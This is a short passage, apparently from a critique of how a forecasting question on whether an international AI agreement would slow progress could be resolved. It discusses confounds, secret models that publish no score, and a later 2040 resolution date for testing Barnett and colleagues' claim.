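Only one of the four combinations can happen, so the result would show whose forecast was better for that combination but could not measure leverage. The governments might also be more willing to sign if they privately expected progress to slow anyway. Requiring negotiations in every case means comparing a deal with negotiations that nearly produced one, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company could also pass the threshold with a secret model and not publish a score.

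Barnett and colleagues could also accept a "no" after a signed agreement, since they allow for delay. To test their stronger claim, forecasters would need to ask the same question with a much later date, such as 2040.
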